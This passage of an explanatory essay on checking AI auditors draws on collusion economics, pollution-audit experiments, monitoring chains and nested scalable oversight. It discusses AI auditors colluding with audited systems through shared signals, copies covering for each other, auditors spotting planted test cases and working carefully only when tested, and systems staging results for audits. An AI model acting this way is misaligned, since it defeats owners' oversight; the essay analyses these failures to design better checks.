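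Testing an audited system and its auditor separately can miss collusion between them. Suppose tests show that a plant's control system fakes its output on one day in ten, and that an AI inspector, which visits daily, skips the furnace on one visit in ten. If the two are independent, the inspector skips the furnace on a faked day about once in a hundred days. But if both follow the same rule based on the date, the inspector skips the furnace on every faked day, or once in ten days. Separate tests would give the same results in both cases.

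*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for agents that bid in auctions. In the paper's setting, each agent's bids have exactly the same distribution as an honest competitor's, but the agents' bids tend to rise and fall together. This hurts the seller, who receives the highest bid. If two bids are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent and 1/2 when they always match.

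When a test examines only one bidder's history, the data has exactly the same distribution whether that bidder is honest or colluding. If the test wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders, it will flag 5% of colluding ones, however much data it has. The proof requires the shared signal behind the bids to be fresh in every round, because a signal that persists from one round to the next leaves a pattern in each bidder's own record.

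The bidders don't have to communicate, since each can derive the signal from public information. Xu and colleagues tested 20 language models, deploying each under three different prompts. After controlling for the details of each order, they found that bids from two deployments of the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for different models. The effect is small. It was also measured in bidders, so it is only an inference that an auditor and an audited system built on the same model would coordinate in the same way.

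An owner can look for coordination by examining both records together. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, tests on pairs of bidders detected it reliably. Coordination is harder to detect in real markets because honest bidders' behavior is also correlated. To keep false alarms at 5% in 24 days of auction data from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, a test would have had to ignore correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. AI auditors present the same difficulty, since judges with no reason to collude also make strongly correlated errors. If an auditor's misses coincide with a system's fakes more often than expected by chance, the owner has a reason to investigate what the auditor knew, but not proof of a cover-up.

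### Human remedies and how well they transfer

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, review the measures that people use against cartels and corrupt officials. Sanctions are the most familiar, and developers can apply them to an AI agent by subtracting points or restricting its tools. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large enough penalty almost eliminated collusion between pricing algorithms. Those algorithms adjusted to each penalty as they learned. Cahyono's agents had only four episodes to respond and no further training, which may be why an unexplained penalty had so little effect.

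Idowu and colleagues also point out that a lasting ban on a model is difficult to enforce, because a developer can copy or slightly alter the model to give it a clean record. Sanctions have limits for people too. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that when a principal cannot commit in advance to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless however severely the law punishes fraud.

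Leniency schemes offer immunity to the first conspirator who confesses. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Such schemes work by making each conspirator afraid that another will confess first. Suppose an inspector has taken a $5,000 bribe and faces a $21,000 fine if the operator confesses first. If confessing means returning the bribe but paying no fine, she does better to confess once she thinks he is more than 24% likely to confess.

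For two copies of one AI model, the fear that the other will confess may be weak. Copies in similar situations are likely to decide alike, so a copy inclined to stay silent has good reason to expect the other to do the same. Leniency also assumes that the parties know they are colluding. Idowu and colleagues doubt that agents always know this when they have drifted into the pattern through training, and an agent cannot confess to something it does not represent as wrongdoing.

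Rewards for whistleblowers attract other informants, including AI agents whose only job is to watch for collusion. People can support an accusation with documents, but an AI agent may offer only a summary or a probability that is hard to check. A bounty for such reports encourages false accusations, and agents might even take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect it. Reports from the monitoring agents would be more useful if each had to cite a record that the owner could inspect independently.

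AI agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect, because they can leave a record of every message and tool call, while people can talk without leaving one. The owner still has to compare the parties' records.

Restricting contact between the parties also suits AI auditors. Sealed bids make it harder for cartels to police their members. Similarly, an owner can hide from the audited system which auditor will check it and stop the two from exchanging free-form messages. This makes bribes and threats difficult, but it doesn't stop copies from protecting each other without communicating, and it prevents an honest auditor from asking the system questions.

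Human regulators rotate their staff so that inspectors don't grow too close to the firms they inspect. The owner of an AI auditor can go further and erase its memory after every audit, but the auditor then loses whatever it has learned about the system. In Cahyono's experiments, erasing both agents' memory worked once the reward had stopped, but replacing one agent while the reward continued was much less effective, even when the replacement was a different model. In 69 of 90 such runs, the pair was waiving the rule again within five episodes.

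## Back-checks, planted cases and pay for auditors

An owner has to check an auditor to find out how far he can trust her reports. He can have a second, independent auditor repeat some of her audits, which is called a back-check. He can also mix planted cases, whose true answers he already knows, with her ordinary ones. Either method shows him how often she is right, so he can tie her pay to her accuracy. If the auditor is an AI model, he can tie its reward in training to its accuracy.

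### What it costs to check an auditor

Suppose the owner of a power plant audits 5% of outcomes at $100 each and back-checks 10% of the audits at $300 each. His average cost per outcome is

0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × 0.10 × $300 = $5.00 + $1.50 = $6.50

The back-checks add only 30% to his bill, but he learns about the auditor slowly from them. For every 1,000 outcomes he gets 50 audits and 5 back-checks. If one audited outcome in ten is a fake positive, he back-checks a fake about once every 2,000 outcomes. To estimate the auditor's detection probability *d* to within ten percentage points, he needs about 100 fakes, which would take about 1,000 back-checks, costing $300,000, and 200,000 outcomes. An AI system in training might produce that many outcomes quickly, but a plant with one outcome a day would take more than five centuries.

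Planted fakes are much cheaper for this purpose because every one of them tests whether the auditor can find a fake. A hundred of them cost $10,000 in audit fees, or $60,000 if each also costs $500 to prepare. The owner also needs planted successes to learn how often the auditor raises false alarms. Planted cases are less realistic than back-checks, which can land on any kind of fake that the system produces, including kinds the owner has never thought of.

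Either method can also deter an auditor from skipping the work, and the arithmetic is the same as for deterring the system from tampering. Suppose an inspector saves $60 by staying home and reporting that the plant is fine. If the back-checker compares only verdicts, he catches her only when he checks a plant that was faking, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The penalty must then be at least $6,000, or sixty times her fee.

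If she also has to record the height of the coal heap, an invented figure will usually be wrong, even on days when the plant ran properly. A back-check soon afterwards would expose it. The chance of catching a skipped visit therefore rises to nearly 10%, and a penalty of little more than $600 is enough. Owners should therefore ask auditors for measurements as well as verdicts. The evidence must also last until the back-checker arrives. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) builds a general theory on this condition.

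### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on reforming auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits of factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Under the usual system, the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

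As safeguards, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm was allowed to audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a reform in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions into groups.

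| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None announced | 20% of readings, on unannounced visits |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Staff of engineering colleges did the back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Their colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter, which kept the average at 45,000.

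Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants in the usual system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of that limit. The back-checkers found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

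Across all the pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings in the usual system met the limits, but the auditors' reports put the figure 29 percentage points higher. The reform reduced this excess of false passes by 23 points, or about 80%. In the terms used for AI audits, the auditors' detection probability rose from at most 0.35 to at most 0.86. (These are the numbers of violations they reported, divided by the numbers the back-checkers found. They are upper limits because some of the reported violations may have been at plants that the back-checkers found compliant.)

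The plants in the reformed group then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was nearly all in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used penalties. It seldom closed or disconnected a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it threatened or imposed these penalties for more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to cut back.

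The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few plants in the usual system had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

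Another arm of the experiment tested more frequent inspections instead of better-motivated auditors. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), says that retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a punishment.

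### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot isolate the effects of random assignment, the central fee and the back-checks, because every plant in the reformed system received all three. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would have been weak alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win more business, whatever a few back-checks revealed. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money from a higher fee, or share it with the plant, and report as before.

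The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the reformed system had been falling from season to season, which is consistent with the plants cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed system but did not jump in the usual system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, beyond the effect of the other changes. But nobody assigned the bonus at random, so something else that changed for the reformed plants at the turn of the year could also have caused the jump.

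The evidence for back-checks is weaker. After a surprise back-check at one of the plants it audited, an audit firm reported more accurately at plants in the usual system, where it had not expected back-checks. Its reports from reformed plants, where it already expected them, did not change.

The data rule out the explanation that the reform simply attracted better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reformed system. A general improvement in the firms' finances can't explain the difference either, because the extra income would have been available for their work under both systems.

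The bonus formula averages the differences between the auditor's readings and the back-checker's, so a reading that is too low for one pollutant can cancel one that is too high for another. Owners of AI auditors can avoid this by averaging the absolute differences instead. The formula also ranks auditors against each other, so if they all became equally careless, half of them would still receive the top rate.

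The two readings can differ even when the auditor is honest. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checker was, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off before the back-check. A bonus based on back-checks would then punish an honest auditor for the plant's deception. Such staging probably does not explain most of the gap in Gujarat, given the low fees and how differently the same firms reported under the two systems. It could become a more serious problem with an AI system that learns to stage outcomes during audits.

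Much of the reform carries over easily to AI audits. The team that builds a system should not choose its auditor, because the team could try several models or sets of instructions and keep the combination that passes its work. The auditor's reward should not depend on a pass either. Two years in Gujarat are too short to show whether such a reform lasts, and Duflo and colleagues mention that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

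### Paying a checker who might not look

Back-checks require someone else to redo the auditor's work. Rahman (2010), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, looks for a contract that avoids this. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it every night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and if the bonus is for reporting a match, he will report a match without counting. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

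To solve this, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. If she has taken some, she pays Bob only when he reports a mismatch. If she hasn't, she pays him only when he reports none. Bob has to count the money to find out which answer will earn his wage.

For this to work, Ann must base the payments on how often she tests Bob. Suppose that counting costs Bob $10 worth of effort, and that Ann takes money on one night in ten. If she pays $20 for any right answer, Bob can report a match every night without looking. He will be right nine times in ten and earn an average of $18 a night. If he counts, he will be left with only $10 after subtracting the cost of his effort.

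Rahman's remedy is to divide the payment for each answer by the probability that it is the right one. Ann would pay $10 / 0.9 = $11.11 for a correct report of no mismatch and $10 / 0.1 = $100 for a correct report of a mismatch. If Bob doesn't count, he now earns an average of $10 whichever answer he gives. If he counts, he earns an average of $20 but spends $10 worth of effort, which leaves him with the same $10, so slightly higher payments make counting the better choice. The payment for passing a test has to rise as tests become rarer, and with one test in a hundred nights it would be $1,000.

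An owner could reward an AI auditor the same way, with a large reward for each planted fake it finds and a small one for each planted success it passes. But very rare tests with very large rewards would probably train it badly, just as rare audits with heavy fines worked poorly in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Applied literally, the contract also punishes Bob for finding a real theft. If a waiter steals $20 on a night when Ann has taken nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the mismatch. This matters little if the payments to the staff already keep them honest, as in Rahman's formal model. But an owner who audits an AI system expects the cases to include fakes he didn't plant, and if he scores reports of those as errors, the auditor will learn not to report them. Parekh and colleagues' test with planted errors raised the same problem.

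Asking the auditor for more detail would help. If Ann took $40 and Bob reports that $60 is missing, Ann can pay him for finding the $40 and look for the other $20. In an AI audit, the owner can base the auditor's reward only on cases whose answers he knows, and have someone investigate any finding he did not plant. The auditor can't distinguish the cases that count towards its reward from the others, so it has to check them all carefully.

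Even a test that works can be expensive, because an owner who leaves a generator idle for an inspector to find loses the electricity it would have produced. Rahman suggests that the owner can avoid this loss by changing something harmless instead, such as the colour of a worker's socks. Similarly, a plant's owner might hang a coloured tag beside the furnace and ask the inspector what colour it is. Her answer shows whether she went to the furnace, but not whether she can recognise a faked day.

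Ordinary variation in what auditors measure can sometimes serve the same purpose as a planted test. Duflo and colleagues point out that pollution levels vary partly at random, so an auditor in Gujarat had to take the measurement to predict what a back-checker would find. An AI auditor whose cases nearly all have the same answer can usually guess it without looking.

### Who could give the test away

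Rahman's contract depends on secrecy. In his formal version, the owner tests a monitor named Robinson by occasionally telling a worker named Friday to idle. Friday could tell Robinson about the instruction, and then Robinson could collect his payment without watching. Rahman acknowledges that the contract is vulnerable to collusion, and he offers a different set of payments under which Friday gains nothing by telling Robinson the truth. But if Robinson is willing to pay for the information, no set of payments can prevent the sale when Friday is the only worker, though preventing it becomes possible with a second worker.

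The owner of an AI system can often plant a test case without involving the system. If the owner puts a finished record straight into the auditor's queue, the audited system has no information about the case and cannot warn anyone. This is harder when the audit takes place while the system is running, or when the auditor asks the system questions, because the system would then have to act out the planted fault, which would reveal the test to it.

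The owner might also cheat. After Bob reports no mismatch, Ann could keep his wage by falsely claiming that she had taken money. A more serious possibility is that the owner and the audited worker want the same thing. If a developer needs a favourable report to sell its system, it gains nothing from an auditor who finds the system's faults. It could tell the auditor which cases are planted, so that she scores perfectly on those and can be lenient with everything else. Customers would then trust a worthless audit because of her excellent record.

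Strulovici illustrates the general problem with an example from sport. A third party could certify that a laboratory had tested an athlete's blood properly, but one would then have to understand the third party's incentives. An owner can give somebody else a sealed list of the planted cases before the audits begin, so that he can't change the answers later. He could still secretly tell the auditor the answers, and customers who suspect this would need planted cases from someone with no interest in the sale.

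### Whether planted cases stand in for real ones

Known-answer tests are common where people have to stay alert. Rahman mentions American airports, where images of bombs sometimes appear on baggage inspectors' screens, and New York police investigators, who left wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, included images of known quality among those its workers judged. These tests measure effort or honesty well, but they measure skill only if the planted case is as hard to recognise as a real one.

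There are good reasons to expect planted fakes to be easier to catch than real ones in AI audits. Planted fakes can only include kinds of cheating that somebody has already thought of. Real fakes have also passed the low-effort measurement and, if the system is in training, tend to be the kinds that earlier audits missed, while neither is necessarily true of planted ones.

The mix of planted cases matters as much as the cases themselves. Suppose again that inspectors expose 90% of altered meters but only 1% of resold electricity. If the owner plants nine altered meters for every case of resale, he will measure a detection probability of 0.81. If the real fakes occur in the opposite proportion, the true probability is 0.10. He would do better to keep separate scores for each kind of fake, which stay useful when the proportions change. He also needs enough cases of each kind, because an auditor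 who finds all 30 planted fakes of one kind could still be missing nearly a tenth of that kind.

The owner's back-checks are probably the best source of realistic cases. When a back-check exposes a fake that an auditor passed, the owner can change the names and dates and plant it for other auditors. A human inspector would soon recognise a repeated case, but an AI auditor with no memory of earlier audits can receive the same case many times. The owner must keep these cases out of the AI's training data, because otherwise it could recall the answers instead of detecting the fakes.

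An auditor may also recognise a planted case without having seen it before. The log might be too tidy, the file dates wrong, or the fault more obvious than real ones usually are. Suppose an auditor exposes 90% of fakes when it works carefully and 30% when it doesn't, and that it works carefully only when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of the planted fakes, it will expose 60% of them, twice its rate on fakes that weren't planted. The auditor could behave this way without intending to deceive anyone. Training that rewards accuracy only on planted cases would favour this behaviour if careful work has a drawback for the auditor, such as a penalty for long investigations.

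Owners can test whether an auditor could recognize planted cases by giving a mix of planted and ordinary cases to another person or model and asking which are which. If this judge can tell them apart, the auditor may be able to as well. If not, the auditor is less likely to, though it may notice things the judge missed. The owner can also compare the auditor's effort on the two kinds of case, such as the number of files it opens before reporting a fault. A clear difference would suggest that the auditor is detecting the planted cases.

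Planting fakes can change the audits it is meant to measure. People miss rare faults more easily, so an inspector who meets a planted fake every week may get better at finding real faults. Her score then applies only while the planting continues, and her performance may drop if the owner stops. An AI auditor that has learned to expect many fakes may instead become too suspicious and reject more real successes.

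### Reviews fixed in advance and reviews guided by judgment

An owner with a limited budget must also decide how to choose the audits he reviews. He could fix the amount of checking before the auditor starts work, or wait for her report and check more closely if an expert finds it suspicious. Accountants in the United States have worked under both approaches. They used to review each other's audits, but after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 a public board took over inspecting the audits of listed companies.

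*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares the two approaches in a model. An investment project is equally likely to be good or bad. The auditor always passes a good project, and she recognises a bad one with probability *β*, which is her effort. A reviewer then examines each project she passes and discovers whether it is good or bad with probability *a*, which measures how intensively he checks. If he finds that she passed a bad project, she pays a penalty *L*, and the project does not go ahead. A bad project that goes ahead costs investors *I*. Effort costs the auditor ½*kβ*², and checking costs the reviewer ½*ca*².

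The auditor weighs the cost of effort against the risk of a penalty. Half of the projects are bad, so the effort that suits her best is

*β* = (*L* / 2*k*) × *a*

She works harder when the penalty is larger or she expects closer checks. This equation holds under both approaches, but under expert judgment *a* is the average intensity of checks on bad projects.

A reviewer who uses his judgment waits for the report and for a private signal *s* about the project. He then chooses

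*a*(*s*) = (*I* / *c*) × P(bad | the auditor passed it, *s*)

A reviewer who fixes his checks in advance has no such signal, but he can take into account that closer checks will make the auditor work harder. If *i* = *I*/*c* and *l* = *L*/*k*, his best choice is the solution between 0 and 1 of

3*la*² − (8 + 4*il*)*a* + 2*i*(*l* + 2) = 0

For example, suppose *I* and *L* are $100 and *c* and *k* are $200, so *i* and *l* are both 0.5. The last equation becomes 1.5*a*² − 9*a* + 2.5 = 0, which gives *a* = 0.29, and the auditor's effort is 0.25 × 0.29 = 0.073. The table compares this case with judgment at its worst and at its best.

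| Type of review | Intensity *a* on bad projects | Auditor's effort *β* | Projects that are bad and slip through | Average loss, with review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, useless signal | 0.24 | 0.061 | 35.6% | $41.28 |
| Fixed in advance | 0.29 | 0.073 | 32.8% | $41.03 |
| Judgment, perfect signal | 0.50 | 0.125 | 21.9% | $32.81 |

The reviewer with a useless signal checks too little, because the auditor has finished her work by the time he reads the report and closer checks can no longer influence it. She expects this and works less hard. The reviewer with a perfect signal doesn't check good projects, so he can check the bad ones closely. Expecting those checks also makes the auditor work harder.

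Gao and colleagues prove that judgment is better for investors when the signal is informative enough, and that fixed inspection is better otherwise. They also study a simple signal that reveals the truth to the reviewer with probability *q* and is otherwise uninformative. In the numerical case, judgment is better for investors once *q* exceeds about 3%, but it lets fewer bad projects through only when *q* exceeds about 20%. Between these values, investors prefer judgment because it saves on checking, even though more bad projects go ahead. An owner who mainly worries about missing a fake should therefore require better expertise before giving up fixed inspections.

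Higher checking costs favour fixed inspection, because they make a reviewer who decides late reluctant to follow up his suspicions. Heavier penalties for the auditor also favour it. If the penalty *L* rises from $100 to $180, the reviewer who fixes his checks in advance raises his checking intensity from 0.29 to 0.33, because each check has more influence on the auditor. The reviewer with a useless signal expects the auditor to be more careful, so he lowers his intensity slightly, from 0.242 to 0.236.

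These results assume that the reviewer is honest and never condemns a good project, and that the auditor truthfully reports what she finds. Gao and colleagues leave for later work the possibility that accountants who review each other's audits will return favours. They also compare pure forms of the two approaches, although real reviewers usually combine them. Combining them seems sensible for AI auditors. The owner would back-check a fixed share of audits at random and also check any that an expert finds suspicious. The random checks protect him if the auditor learns to avoid what makes the expert suspicious, and they let him estimate the auditor's errors without relying on the expert's hunches.

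The owner should also keep checking the same share of cases at random when the results are good. An AI auditor in training responds to the checks it receives, so announcing a policy has no effect on it unless the checks are carried out. If the owner reduces the checks because the auditor has become accurate, he removes part of the reward that made it accurate.

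## Chains of auditors and where they must end

Whoever does the back-checks and keeps the list of planted cases may also be careless or corrupt. If every auditor needs an auditor, the owner of a power plant must hire a second inspector to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. He can't hire inspectors forever, so he needs some other reason to trust the last one.

In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Hurwicz (2007) argues that officials clearly need oversight, and that in many places it works reasonably well without an infinite supply of guards. He takes the problem from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put a wife under guard because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz disagrees with him, and also with a character in Plato's *Republic* who called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

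### Three guards in a circle

One of Hurwicz's suggestions needs only three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. He adds that the circle succeeds if watching people is enough to make them truthful, but whether watching has that effect is most of what the owner wanted to know.

Strulovici (2021) objects in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that guards in a circle indirectly control the guards who check them. If guard 1 steals from the treasure, guard 2 should report him. But guard 2 answers to guard 3, who answers to guard 1. Guard 1 can therefore promise to overlook guard 3's failings if guard 3 keeps guard 2 quiet. The pairs of AI agents that learned to waive a rule for each other formed the smallest possible circle, since each judged the other's work.

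Hurwicz's other suggestions end the chain without adding another guard. A car park can have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power to discourage it in others. Voters can dismiss a supervisor who tolerates corrupt staff. Ambition can help too. In one agency, staff passed a share of their bribes up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation that also advanced their own careers.

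### Deals between neighbours

Strulovici examines a chain that has none of these supports. Suppose a plant's operator may fake a day's output. The first inspector can investigate at cost *c*, and if the operator faked the output, she finds proof with probability *λ*. She then either accuses him or ends the matter by reporting that she found nothing. If she accuses him, a second inspector can investigate whether she had proof, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. An accusation without proof counts as wrongdoing even if the operator is guilty. If the second inspector accuses the first, a third can investigate the second, and so on without limit. Inspector *n* earns *R*ₙ for an accusation, and the person she accuses pays a penalty of *P*ₙ₋₁.

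An inspector who finds proof can hide it in return for a payment from the guilty party. To prevent this, the owner must offer her

*R*ₙ ≥ *P*ₙ₋₁ + *α*ₙ₊₁*P*ₙ

where *α*ₙ₊₁ is the chance that the next inspector will falsely accuse her if she reports what she found. This is the earlier condition against bribery, for bribes that lose no value on the way, plus compensation for the risk she takes by reporting.

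A large reward also tempts her to accuse people without looking. The owner can deter that only if the expected penalty for an invented accusation is at least as large as the reward:

*R*ₙ ≤ (*λβ*ₙ₊₁ + *δ*ₙ₊₁)*P*ₙ

Here *β*ₙ₊₁ is the chance that the next inspector investigates and reports truthfully, and *δ*ₙ₊₁ is the chance that she makes an accusation whatever she finds. Truthful investigators miss some inventions, so the sum in brackets is below 1 and the penalty *P*ₙ must be larger than the reward *R*ₙ. But the next inspector will take a bribe unless her own reward is at least *P*ₙ, so rewards have to rise at every level.

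Suppose the owner can pay at most *R* for any accusation. An inspector will go to the expense of investigating only if a blind accusation is risky enough, which requires the next inspector to check truthfully with probability at least *c*/*R*. Strulovici shows that each reward must then be at least *G* times the one before, where

*G* = 1 / (*λ*(*c*/*R*) + (1 − *c*/*R*))

If *λ* = 0.8, *c* = 1 and *R* = 10, *G* is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Rewards that start at the cost of an investigation and grow by 2% a level will pass the cap within about 114 levels. If *R* were 100, passing the cap would take about 2,300 levels.

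Truthful checking then fails at every level. If an inspector knows that the next one's verdict will not depend on the truth, she gains nothing by investigating, so the inspector before her has no reason to investigate either, and so on back to the start of the chain. Strulovici proves that if detection is imperfect and rewards are capped, no inspector investigates and reports truthfully in any equilibrium without collusion. Allowing collusion does not help, because inspectors would sell their genuine findings, and any accusations they still made would be fabricated.

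The 2% figure is a very cautious lower bound. An inspector who reports honestly faces a false accusation with probability *δ*ₙ₊₁, so that term appears in both conditions and cancels out. This leaves *P*ₙ₋₁ ≤ *λβ*ₙ₊₁*P*ₙ, so penalties must rise by at least 25% per level. They would pass a cap of 10 in about 11 levels.

Even 11 levels is far more than any owner is likely to use. The chain continues only while each inspector accuses the one before, so the theorem depends on people reasoning backwards from events that almost never happen. An AI auditor in training learns from the cases it meets, so a level it never reaches may never affect it. The temptations of bribes and invented accusations matter more in practice, because both are present at the first level and raising the reward to prevent bribes makes invented accusations more attractive.

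### How much depends on the assumptions

The inspectors in this chain can end the matter by reporting that they found nothing, and nobody checks whether that was true. An owner worried about missed fakes would want to check those reports most of all. When Strulovici allows checks on both kinds of report, the condition becomes

*P*ₙ₋₁ ≤ *λ*ᵈ*β*ᵈ*P*ᵈ + *λ*ᵃ*β*ᵃ*P*ᵃ

where *a* marks what happens after an accusation and *d* what happens after a report that nothing was wrong. Penalties are certain to grow without limit only if *λ*ᵃ + *λ*ᵈ is below 1. If investigators expose 80% of both kinds of wrongdoing, the sum is 1.6 and the theorem no longer applies, since an inspector who hides a fake now risks a penalty for her silence.

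But the next inspector has to check often. If she investigates a share *q* of reports, constant penalties can satisfy the condition only if 1.6*q* is at least 1, so she must check at least 62.5% of them. If she checks 10%, as in the earlier example of back-checks, each penalty must be about six times the one before. An owner could perhaps impose one such increase, but not several.

Another assumption is that neighbours can make deals without losing any value. If only a share *k* of each bribe reaches the inspector, penalties in the original chain need to rise by a factor of *k*/*λ*, so they don't need to rise at all when *k* is 0.8 or less. For instance, suppose that bribes lose half their value and an investigation costs 1. By the model's payoffs, a reward of 4.3 and a penalty of 6.5 at every level can then sustain a chain in which 70% of inspectors investigate truthfully. The owner therefore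 only needs to make bribery wasteful, for example by hiding from each auditor who will check her.

Strulovici also assumes one monitor per level. With two, a guilty inspector would have to buy the silence of each monitor who found proof. But if the two disagree, someone must decide which to believe. In the earlier paper, on ethical agents, Strulovici considers a central authority that collects independent reports from monitors and pays them when their reports match. An authority that wants a particular answer can secretly help the monitors agree on it, so the authority needs a monitor too. The monitors might also agree on an answer in advance without the authority's help.

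### One auditor who is reliably honest

The theorem applies only to inspectors who care about nothing but their payoffs. Suppose everyone knows that the third inspector is honest. If the operator faces a $10,000 penalty for faking, the first inspector's reward must be at least $10,000. If the second inspector always checks truthfully and detects 80% of false accusations, the first inspector's penalty for making one must be $12,500. The second inspector's reward must then also be $12,500, and her penalty for a false accusation must be $15,625. The increases stop there, because the third inspector would refuse a bribe even without a reward. She doesn't need to be especially skilled, since these figures assume that she also misses one false accusation in five.

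Strulovici points out that an agent with only a small probability *p* of being honest can still support the others if their rewards and penalties are on the order of 1/*p*. If a $1,000 penalty is enough when the checker is certain to be honest, the penalty must be roughly $20,000 when the checker has a 5% chance of being honest. This approach is less useful for AI auditors than for people, because rare checks with heavy penalties have already proved a poor way to train AI systems.

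The honest agent's reputation matters as much as her honesty. Strulovici's example is a doping test with two blood samples, A and B, at different laboratories. Once the first laboratory has used up sample A, nobody can contradict the second's report on sample B, so a self-interested second laboratory reports whatever suits it. The first laboratory expects this and has no reason to test its own sample properly. But if everyone believes the second laboratory is honest, the authorities can judge the first by the second's findings, which gives the first a reason to test properly even if the belief is wrong. A good reputation alone would not keep AI auditors honest during training, since they respond only to the checks they actually receive.

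The chain can also end if checking does not use up the evidence. People can reread a mathematical proof any number of times, so a later reader could always contradict a careless one. Strulovici proves that purely self-interested investigators can uncover the truth in such cases, if the rewards are large enough and depend on whether later findings support their reports. A large but limited supply of evidence is not enough. If each test uses up one of 1,000 samples, some laboratory might eventually hold the last one, and the incentives fail just as they do with two samples.

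An owner can make an audit repeatable, like checking a proof, by saving everything needed to redo it, such as the agent's files, the logs and the test programs. But repeating the audit will not reveal a fault in the original evidence. Over fifteen years, police in Germany, France and Austria found the same DNA in samples from 40 crime scenes and attributed it to a serial killer, but it came from a woman who worked in the factory that made their cotton swabs.

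### Chains of increasingly able models

A chain of honest auditors can also fail because its members are not good enough at detecting wrongdoing. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem by looking for ways that people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly more capable one. If that succeeds, the more capable model becomes trusted and supervises the next, until the chain reaches the system the developer wants to use.

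Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

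*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

A model's general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and gave each model two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They assume that skill stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. The line can differ between Guards and Houdinis, because a gain in general ability may help one role more than the other.

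Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that a gain in general ability adds equally to both kinds of skill, and that a Guard has an advantage of *e* points over an equally able Houdini. If *n* equal steps cover a total gap of Δ points, the formula becomes

P(success) = [1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *e*)/400)]^(−*n*)

Adding a step makes each match easier but also adds a match that the Guard could lose. The table shows the result for a gap of 500 points.

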